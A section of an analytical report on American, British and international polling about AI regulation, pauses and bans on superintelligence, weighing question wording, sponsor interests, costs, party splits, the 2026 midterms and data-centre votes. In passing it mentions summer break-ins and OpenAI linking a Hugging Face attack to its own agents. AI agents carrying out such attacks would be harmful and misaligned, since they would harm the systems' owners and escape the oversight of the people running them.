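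Britain takes over the G20 presidency at a summit in Miami in December 2026. It will probably avoid any substantial move there and begin with private talks, according to a Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the plans called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain might start with the countries most ready to agree. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act.

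## What surveys find about public support for government oversight

American polls that seem to show huge majorities for controlling AI measure three different things: worry about AI, support for regulation in general, and support for government control over whether anyone builds superintelligence. A person can worry about losing a job to AI without wanting a new law, or want a law against deepfakes without having thought about superintelligence.

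News reports can confuse concern about the pace of AI development with support for slowing it. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70% of Americans under 30 think the technology should be slowed. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the poll behind the article, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked whether people thought AI was developing "too fast". People can think so without supporting a policy to slow it.

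### Worry about AI

In an AP-NORC poll of Americans in late September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Respondents were only rating how important a goal was, so someone who trusts the White House accord could give the same answer as someone who wants a ban.

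In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that only 33% thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can be true because people can be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. The lower figure better indicates how many people share the fear behind proposals to ban superintelligence.

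Americans are more afraid of other AI risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. A ban on superintelligence would leave most of these dangers in place, since criminals can hack systems and employers can cut jobs with much weaker AI.

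People are using AI more despite their worries about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but people split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

### Support for regulation in general

In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government's efforts to regulate AI have been too little, too much or about right. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered "too little", 22% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". In the ABC poll in October, two-thirds also said the federal government was not doing enough. Both polls used panels meant to represent all adults, so their agreement is good evidence that most Americans want more regulation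 of AI.

The ABC interviews began ten days after the companies signed the White House accord. The share of respondents saying the government was doing too little was about the same as in the summer, which suggests that the accord had not satisfied people who wanted more oversight.

But neither question specifies what the government should regulate. Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy (69% expected a negative impact) and on children's safety online (61%). Many of those who answered "too little" may have been thinking of their children's use of chatbots, so the 68% doesn't show support for licensing frontier models.

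Many people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026).

In a Fox News poll in May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

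Even larger majorities support particular safeguards. In the polling firm Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported making companies disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted an independent review before companies deployed such systems, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards.

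Such results depend partly on the answers a pollster offers. In 2024, the research firm Public First let Americans say that a policy should happen now, that it was a bad idea, or, as a middle option, that it was not needed yet but might be later. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% wanted companies to disclose details of their models and safety testing right away. Two years of news may explain part of the difference from Verasight's 89%, and the middle option probably explains some of it too, because people who liked an idea but saw no hurry could choose it. Public First also found that 60% agreed the country should move cautiously before writing new AI laws, which means many people must have wanted both caution and new rules.

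Americans want this regulation but don't trust the government to do it well. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry mainly served the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Outside review may do so well in polls because it doesn't require people to trust the companies, or to trust politicians directly.

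In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead in regulating AI, 15% said the states should and 33% were unsure. That is some support for a national law, but not necessarily for one that displaces state laws, because states can add their own rules while the federal government leads.

### Support for control over superintelligence

Few surveys ask about superintelligence at all. Annenberg's questionnaire never mentions it, and the AP-NORC and ABC results described above concern AI in general.

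The most detailed survey on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, which questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" and considered possible benefits and risks of each. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports these main results:

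- 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 57% said the same of expert-level AI, made up of 40% who wanted to wait for proof and 17% who said never.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This was a separate question that happened to produce the same figure.
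- 5% thought developers should build either kind of AI "as quickly as possible".

The institute describes the first result in two ways that don't quite match. In its list of highlights, the 64% includes both people who want to wait and people who say never, but a later sentence could mean that 64% want to wait and others say never. The result for expert-level AI, which is plainly a sum of the two groups, suggests that the first reading is right. The institute's summary doesn't split the 64%, so it doesn't show how many people want a permanent ban. For expert-level AI, more than twice as many people would wait as would never allow it.

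The institute's 5% probably measures how many people want AI developed as quickly as possible, although the institute presents them as the only people content with how companies develop it today. Few people would choose "as quickly as possible" for any powerful technology, even if they had no complaint about the present pace. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 5% wanted to speed up and another 14% wanted to keep going at the current pace, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

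A larger reason for caution is that the sponsor campaigns on the issue. The institute published the survey in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence, and the survey's wording closely resembles the Statement's demands. "Until proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because agreeing requires nothing of the respondent and the phrase leaves open what would count as proof. The result still has some value, but an independent pollster might well have found a smaller majority.

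People did not expect to get what they wanted. About half thought companies would develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. The full report by the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that people most wanted international scientific organisations to decide on development, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then the companies. That ranking fits an inspectorate better than a White House committee.

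Public First's May 2024 survey is a useful comparison because its partner, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, wants the United States to stay at the frontier of AI. The survey polled more than 2,000 adults, according to the Center's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024). Only 23% thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, which the survey defined as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Asked what such a system would probably do, 47% expected it to seek power for itself and 40% expected it to try to destroy human civilisation. Only about 30% expected it to speed up economic growth radically.

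In the same survey, 44% said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to build superintelligence. Many respondents were therefore giving an opinion on a goal they had just heard of, and such new opinions can change easily. The figure is also more than two years old. Since then, Meta has put "superintelligence" in the name of its AI division, a senator has tried to ban the technology, and the president has signed an accord named after it. More people have probably heard of superintelligence by now, but they may be less sure what it means, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. If a poll doesn't define the word, respondents could be giving their opinions of existing products such as ChatGPT.

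People can dislike the goal without wanting the government to forbid it. About a third of Public First's respondents wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, and about a third wanted it to continue at the same pace. 22% wanted a ban on new research into AI, while 35% called it a bad idea. That ban would cover far more than superintelligence, so the answers don't conflict with the Future of Life Institute's, but they show that support depends heavily on exactly what would be prohibited.

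Two polls from 2023 asked about prohibition more directly. In September, the AI Policy Institute found that 63% of voters favoured regulation that actively prevents superintelligent AI. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to non-human minds, found in its survey on AI, morality and sentience that 63% of adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Both results are close to the Future of Life Institute's 64%, although the three polls used different wording. This agreement suggests that a majority reacts against smarter-than-human AI when a pollster explains it. The polls don't show how strongly people feel, or whether they would accept the drawbacks of a ban.

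Common Dreams reported in September that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

| What it measures | Pollster | When | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast |
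| Worry | Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
| Worry | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How great is the risk of human extinction from AI's growth? | 33% high |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount? | 68% too little |
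| Regulation | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Two-thirds say no |
| Regulation | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% yes |
| Regulation | Verasight | Published 13 July 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% yes |
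| Superintelligence | Dupont and colleagues | May 2024 | Over 2,000 US adults | Is trying to create a superintelligence a good idea? | 23% yes |
| Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and when? | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

### The trend since 2019

Public support for managing AI carefully predates ChatGPT. In January 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, based on a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They found that 82% thought AI and robots should be carefully managed. The public had no settled view on whether to develop machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, which is close to AGI, with 31% in support and 27% opposed.

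Worry grew sharply around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then stayed near that level, at 50% in 2025. In Monmouth University polls, the share who worried that AI might threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. In the 2023 poll, 55% also favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines.

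Other polls that year found more support for regulation than for stopping. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, estimated in spring 2023 that 70% of American adults wanted AI regulated similarly to medicines, while 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one. In July, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

Recent changes are easier to measure because several pollsters have repeated their questions:

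| Question | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in day-to-day life? | Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm: 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll | No: 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Yes: 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |
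| How confident are you that the US government can regulate AI effectively? | Pew Research Center | Little or not at all: 62% (2024), 67% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's April 2025 figures appear in the Future of Life Institute's summary, and its March 2026 figures in AllMind's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*.

Public opinion of AI soured between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

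The summer's break-ins seem to have changed public opinion very little. Quinnipiac asked its question about harm before and after them, and the result moved by two points. Comparing pollsters on the pace of AI is less reliable. Pew found 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly in February, YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. These results are close, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people who gave a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly" in the Pew poll, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The difference could come entirely from how the pollsters treated undecided people.

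Annenberg's summer interviews ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so they can't show whether that news changed public opinion. The survey's three-point rise since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance. Public opinion about AI can change quickly on local issues, however. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

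There is less evidence on treaties. University of Maryland surveys found that support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in a later survey. Respondents saw arguments for and against the treaty before deciding. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban, as several plans for superintelligence do. But a weapon that kills without human orders is easier to understand than superintelligence, so the result may not carry over to a treaty on superintelligence.

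### Party, age and use of AI

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation, but the Democratic majorities are larger. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, and in the ABC poll the figures were 80% and 54%. Independents fall in between or close to Republicans. Annenberg's figures for independents are less certain, because its press release gave 72% for the spring and its full tables give 61%.

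Democrats and Republicans may be diverging on whether AI is moving too fast. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was. In September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. President Trump attacked calls for a slowdown between the polls, which might have persuaded some Republicans, but two polls by different organisations are weak evidence of a change.

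Confidence in the regulator varies with which party holds the presidency. In 2024, under President Biden, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. A law that gives an agency wide discretion may therefore lose support among one party's voters whenever the presidency changes parties.

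In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party more on AI, 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. Thirty percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and Republicans who don't identify with his MAGA movement were evenly split on it.

Young adults use AI a lot but are among its harshest critics. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. YouGov's results seem to contradict this, since 28% of adults under 45 said AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. This may be because YouGov's younger group combines people in their twenties with many in their thirties and forties, who are the least keen on regulation. In Annenberg's survey, which used narrower age groups, 74% of people under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49 and 70% of those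 65 and over.

Most people say the government has done too little, whether or not they use AI. Annenberg found this view among 63% of heavy users, 70% of light users and 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The sample had 483 heavy users and 253 non-users, so a gap of up to about nine points between them could be due to chance, and the actual gap was eight. The Future of Life Institute reports that people who know more about AI see more of both its benefits and its dangers, and want tighter safeguards. These findings count against the idea that support for regulation comes mainly from ignorance and will fade as people get used to the technology.

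### Britain, the EU, China and the rest of the world

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. It found that 60% supported banning the development of smarter-than-human AI and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The 60% figure is close to the American ones, but like them it comes from a survey whose sponsor had a strong interest in the result.

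The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, asked more general questions in a survey published in 2025. They found that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The British government does not yet have this power over frontier models, but most respondents were probably thinking of products they might use when they answered.

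The EU's regular opinion surveys focus on AI in everyday life. A 2024 Eurobarometer survey, which had no questions about superintelligence, found that 84% of people in the EU thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work.

The best-known surveys comparing China with other countries measure enthusiasm for AI. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the population, so the true gap may be smaller. The survey did not ask about superintelligence. People can enjoy using a chatbot and still oppose building something nobody can control, so enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of what Chinese people would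 think of a limit on the most powerful systems.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest international study of attitudes to AI regulation, surveying more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation. The questions covered trust in AI and its use at work and in society, not superintelligence, so the results don't show whether people outside the United States and Britain would support a worldwide prohibition.

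## Whether that support holds when the policy is specific, costly or on the ballot

The results of two polls from September 2026 seem to differ on how much Americans want to restrict AI, probably mostly because the pollsters asked different questions. In one, 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause work on advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. In the other, by CBS News, people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

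### Backing a ban without wanting to stop

Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders/Casar bill for an AI pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, which leaves about 7% undecided. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. In a CBS survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, very few wanted AI development to stop completely.

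A person could consistently give both answers. The bill's sponsors say the pause would end once a regulator has written rules, and only superintelligence would stay illegal. Someone who wants AI to slow down could see that as a slowdown, but "stopping AI development" sounds like giving up all of it, including the scientific advances that CBS found people were optimistic about.

The answers a poll offers also affect how much support it finds. A voter asked about a bill can only support it, oppose it or decline to answer, so people who want some restraint but find the bill too strong have no answer that fits. In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, according to The Greek Courier (2026). When the choice was between a ban and no regulation at all, support for a ban rose to 30%, while 34% chose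 no regulation and more than a third chose neither.

The bill also combines two policies, and a voter who likes one may accept the other. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing it. Support for the pause was 20 points lower than support for the bill. The two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people, but a pause that lasts until safety rules exist is also easier to accept than one with no stated end.

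Data for Progress published its result on 9 September, two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so its respondents were judging a short description. They could not have read in the bill that company executives could go to prison for 20 years, or that the pause would cover further training of models like GPT-4. When Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill, it said the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". A poll that used such language would find very high support, because hardly anyone would favour letting oligarchs build such machines.

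Three days before interviews for its poll began, CBS broadcast an interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said, "What we need to do is not stop. We need to slow down" (CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026)). The poll's headline finding is worded almost the same way. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had heard that week, though many probably held that view already.

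The 68% is reasonable evidence that the bill appeals to voters in both parties when they hear a brief description of it, but much weaker evidence of how they would feel after months of advertising against it.

### Agreeing, guessing and helping the sponsor

Many people say yes to whatever a pollster proposes. Pew once asked Americans whether they agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, and 55% did. When Pew offered good diplomacy as the alternative, only 33% chose military strength. Most polls on AI safeguards ask whether people support a proposal without offering an alternative, which probably inflates the large majorities for disclosure, audits and off switches.

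Because people tend to agree with survey statements, the share who reject criticisms of AI may be higher than polls show. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. About two-thirds thought that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits. The statements were about AI in general, but the responses suggest that few people object in principle to building intelligent machines. Support for banning superintelligence is therefore more likely to rest on fear of losing control, and to weaken if people came to believe that the problem had been solved.

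People also give opinions on subjects they have never considered. In a study from around 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Superintelligence, unlike the Act, is a real subject, but 44% of respondents in Public First's 2024 survey had not known that companies were trying to build it.

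In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 people who had taken its spring survey, 93% of the original group. The share saying the government had done too little on AI rose by only three points. The same rise could have occurred even if a third of the sample had changed their minds, with 18% moving towards that answer and 15% moving away from it. Researchers therefore have to compare each person's two answers to find out how firm opinions are.

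Sponsors can influence a poll by choosing its questions and which answers to publicise, and several of the autumn's polls of voters came from groups with something to gain. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Another poll was for a new organisation run by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that it covered 1,502 registered voters, and that both parties' voters wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group that campaigns against the power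 of large technology companies, published its own results in *Instead of Listening to Americans*.

| Poll | Interest in the result | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Progressive firm, testing a bill from two progressives | Do you support the pause and the ban? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Sells advice on public reputation | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
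| Bores's organisation | Campaigns for AI regulation | Is AI moving too fast? | Half say yes |
| Demand Progress | Campaigns against big technology companies | Must companies prove a system safe before release? | 79% say yes |

All of these groups had an interest in finding that the public was worried. Bryson Gillette advises companies on their reputation, so it benefits when they worry about public distrust. Its survey also found that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over a superintelligence. The 58% opposition it found is still useful, because the survey defined superintelligence clearly and the result is well below the highest figures from campaign groups. But opposing what companies do is a weaker position than wanting it to be a crime, and some of the 58% may have been reacting to the word "companies".

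In Bores's poll, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. This is the poll's most believable result, because a sponsor who wanted to make AI a major election issue had no reason to invent it.

### When the question includes a cost

Most poll questions about AI safety don't mention the downsides of acting on it. Support can fall when a question does, as it did in Pew's polling before the Iraq war. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein and 25% opposed it, coincidentally the same split as on the Sanders–Casar bill. When Pew added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43%.

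Nobody has shown that a realistic price would reduce support for a ban on superintelligence by as much. The questions that do mention a cost mostly mention a mild one, slower progress:

- Demand Progress found that 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress.
- The Searchlight Institute found that roughly two-thirds wanted safety and privacy rules even if those slowed American development compared with China's.
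- A Gallup result that Demand Progress cites found that 80% wanted the government to prioritise AI safety even if it slowed development.

All of these are majorities, which counts against the idea that support disappears once people hear about a downside. But "slower progress" may not seem like a drawback to the many people who already think AI is moving too fast. None of the three questions mentions the drawbacks that opponents of a ban would advertise, such as a delayed cancer treatment, a fall in the value of pension funds that own technology shares, or a regional economy losing its largest construction project.

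The public seems less persuaded than Washington by the argument that the US must develop AI quickly to compete with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. According to the Los Angeles Times, slightly fewer than half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026 said it was highly important for the government to compete with other countries such as China on AI. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

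Neither question requires people to give up one goal for another. Fox paired speed with beating China and care with managing risk, but voters could choose care and believe the country could still stay ahead. AP-NORC let people rate every goal as important. A harder question would describe a specific loss, such as a two-year American pause that would probably let China build the strongest models. Republicans rated competition with China more highly than Democrats did in the AP-NORC poll, so that version would probably reduce the bill's 63% support among Republicans most.

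A survey experiment can show how much any of this matters. The researcher gives randomly chosen halves of one sample different versions of a question, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. Comparing separate polls can't isolate that effect, because they also differ in sample, date and subject. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of more than about 4.4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. An experiment of that size is cheap by the standards of political research, and a pollster could use it to test support for the Sanders–Casar bill with and without its prison sentences, or with and without a Chinese lead.

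Published experiments on AI have mostly measured how worried people are. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from ordinary problems. It also means that a news story read shortly before a poll can make respondents more worried, although the experiments didn't test whether this changes their views on a law.

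Another approach is to give people both sides before asking for their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) designed a 20-minute questionnaire in August 2025 that gives respondents background information, then arguments for and against each AI policy. This reduces guessing and makes it harder to agree without thinking. The Future of Life Institute's survey did something similar, although campaigners wrote its descriptions. Even a balanced survey would only show what voters think after 20 minutes of study, which few of them will do before an election.

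### Whom people would trust

A specific law also needs someone to carry it out. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, using a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. They first asked how important it was for a "responsible entity" to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10.

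The next question was whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked a public-private or multinational partnership.

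Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents probably meant that, but it is also the natural answer for someone who distrusts everyone on the list or wants nobody to operate such systems. The survey was about AI that might rival people, and respondents had no option to say it should not be built.

The researchers then tested how people's other views predicted their choice. They used a multinomial logit model, in which

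ln(P(option) ÷ P(none of the above)) = a + b × rating + the effects of age, income and other factors

Compared with someone who rated the importance of monitoring at 5, a person who rated it at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" (b = 0.208), 1.7 times the odds of choosing the US government (b = 0.111) and 0.6 times the odds of choosing private firms (b = −0.097). Here b is the change in log odds for each one-point increase in the rating.

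Fear of China had less effect on these choices than American politicians might expect. People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government, with odds about twice as high at a concern rating of 10 as at 5. But they were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. Respondents who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose each of the listed options, including no oversight at all, over "none of the above". That rating seems mainly to separate people who had an opinion about who should run AI from those who didn't.

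These results give some support to international oversight, but "a multinational partnership" is an attractive phrase that doesn't specify the partners. It could mean the United States and its allies, or a body in which China has a veto. The question was also about who should operate AI, and a voter might trust an agency to inspect a laboratory but not to run one. "Public-private partnership" is just as vague. President Trump could use it to describe the White House accord, and a Democrat could use it to describe licensed auditors with the power to block a release.

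Other polls help explain why neither government nor industry does well alone. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023 (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) had confidence. In May, two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

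Even fewer people trust the companies on safety. In a survey of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority, according to Common Dreams. Self-policing is therefore the least trusted of the main proposals. But distrust of government is also an obstacle for a law like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which relies on a new department, because opponents could campaign against the department without having to defend superintelligence.

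### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The result is poor evidence of what voters wanted done about superintelligence, though some Democrats treated it as a reason to act on AI. People voting for a member of Congress also weigh prices, immigration, the president and much else, and AI came last among the issues listed in Bores's September poll. In the AP-NORC poll that month, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the subject, so a voter who cared about it had no obvious party to choose.

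Most leading Democrats had not asked for a mandate to stop AI either. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found in August that likely presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause. They may have become bolder after the summer's break-ins got more attention, but candidates who expected a pause to win votes would have had good reason to endorse one before the election.

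Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Groups that want stronger safeguards were expected to spend about $50 million on the midterms, according to The Greek Courier. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them, Public First Action, in February 2026. None of these figures shows how much either side had spent by election day.

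Bores's own campaign is the clearest example of that spending. The industry made him one of its main targets when he ran for Congress in New York, and he lost. His defeat doesn't show that voters disliked AI regulation, because he faced other strong candidates and the race involved many issues. At least some of the industry-funded advertising attacked the work that Palantir, his former employer, had done for immigration enforcement. That choice suggests the group's strategists didn't think opposing AI rules was popular with those voters.

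The money could still influence policy. A legislator who has seen a colleague targeted by a multimillion-dollar campaign may avoid AI bills even if most voters like them, because AI is a low priority for those voters and the top priority for the donors. This is a common way for popular policies to fail. The large majorities in polls would offset the spending only if the public cared more about AI, or if politicians believed it did.

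### Votes about data centres

Voters can affect data centres more easily than any other part of the AI industry, because local officials approve land use and are often elected. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed having one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH. In an AP poll, about 60% supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties.

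Most of the reasons are local or environmental. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 18% named water use as a major concern, 18% energy consumption and 14% wider environmental effects. Another 14% said their top concern was negative views of AI itself, which could be about lost jobs or fake videos as easily as about machines that nobody can control.

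In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centres and a third saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Even if everyone who saw that risk also opposed data centres, at least half of the opponents did not see a high risk of extinction.

An earlier test of what matters to these voters came in Georgia in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats from Republicans on the state commission that regulates electricity prices. Rising bills and the power needs of data centres were major issues in the campaign. The winners can influence who pays for new power stations, but they have no say over what companies train in the data centres.

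Someone who would happily use a superintelligence built in another state can therefore still vote against a local data centre. Another voter who is terrified of superintelligence might approve the data centre because it will pay for a school and stopping it would only move the chips elsewhere. The result of a ballot measure on one site therefore doesn't show what either voter thinks about AI.

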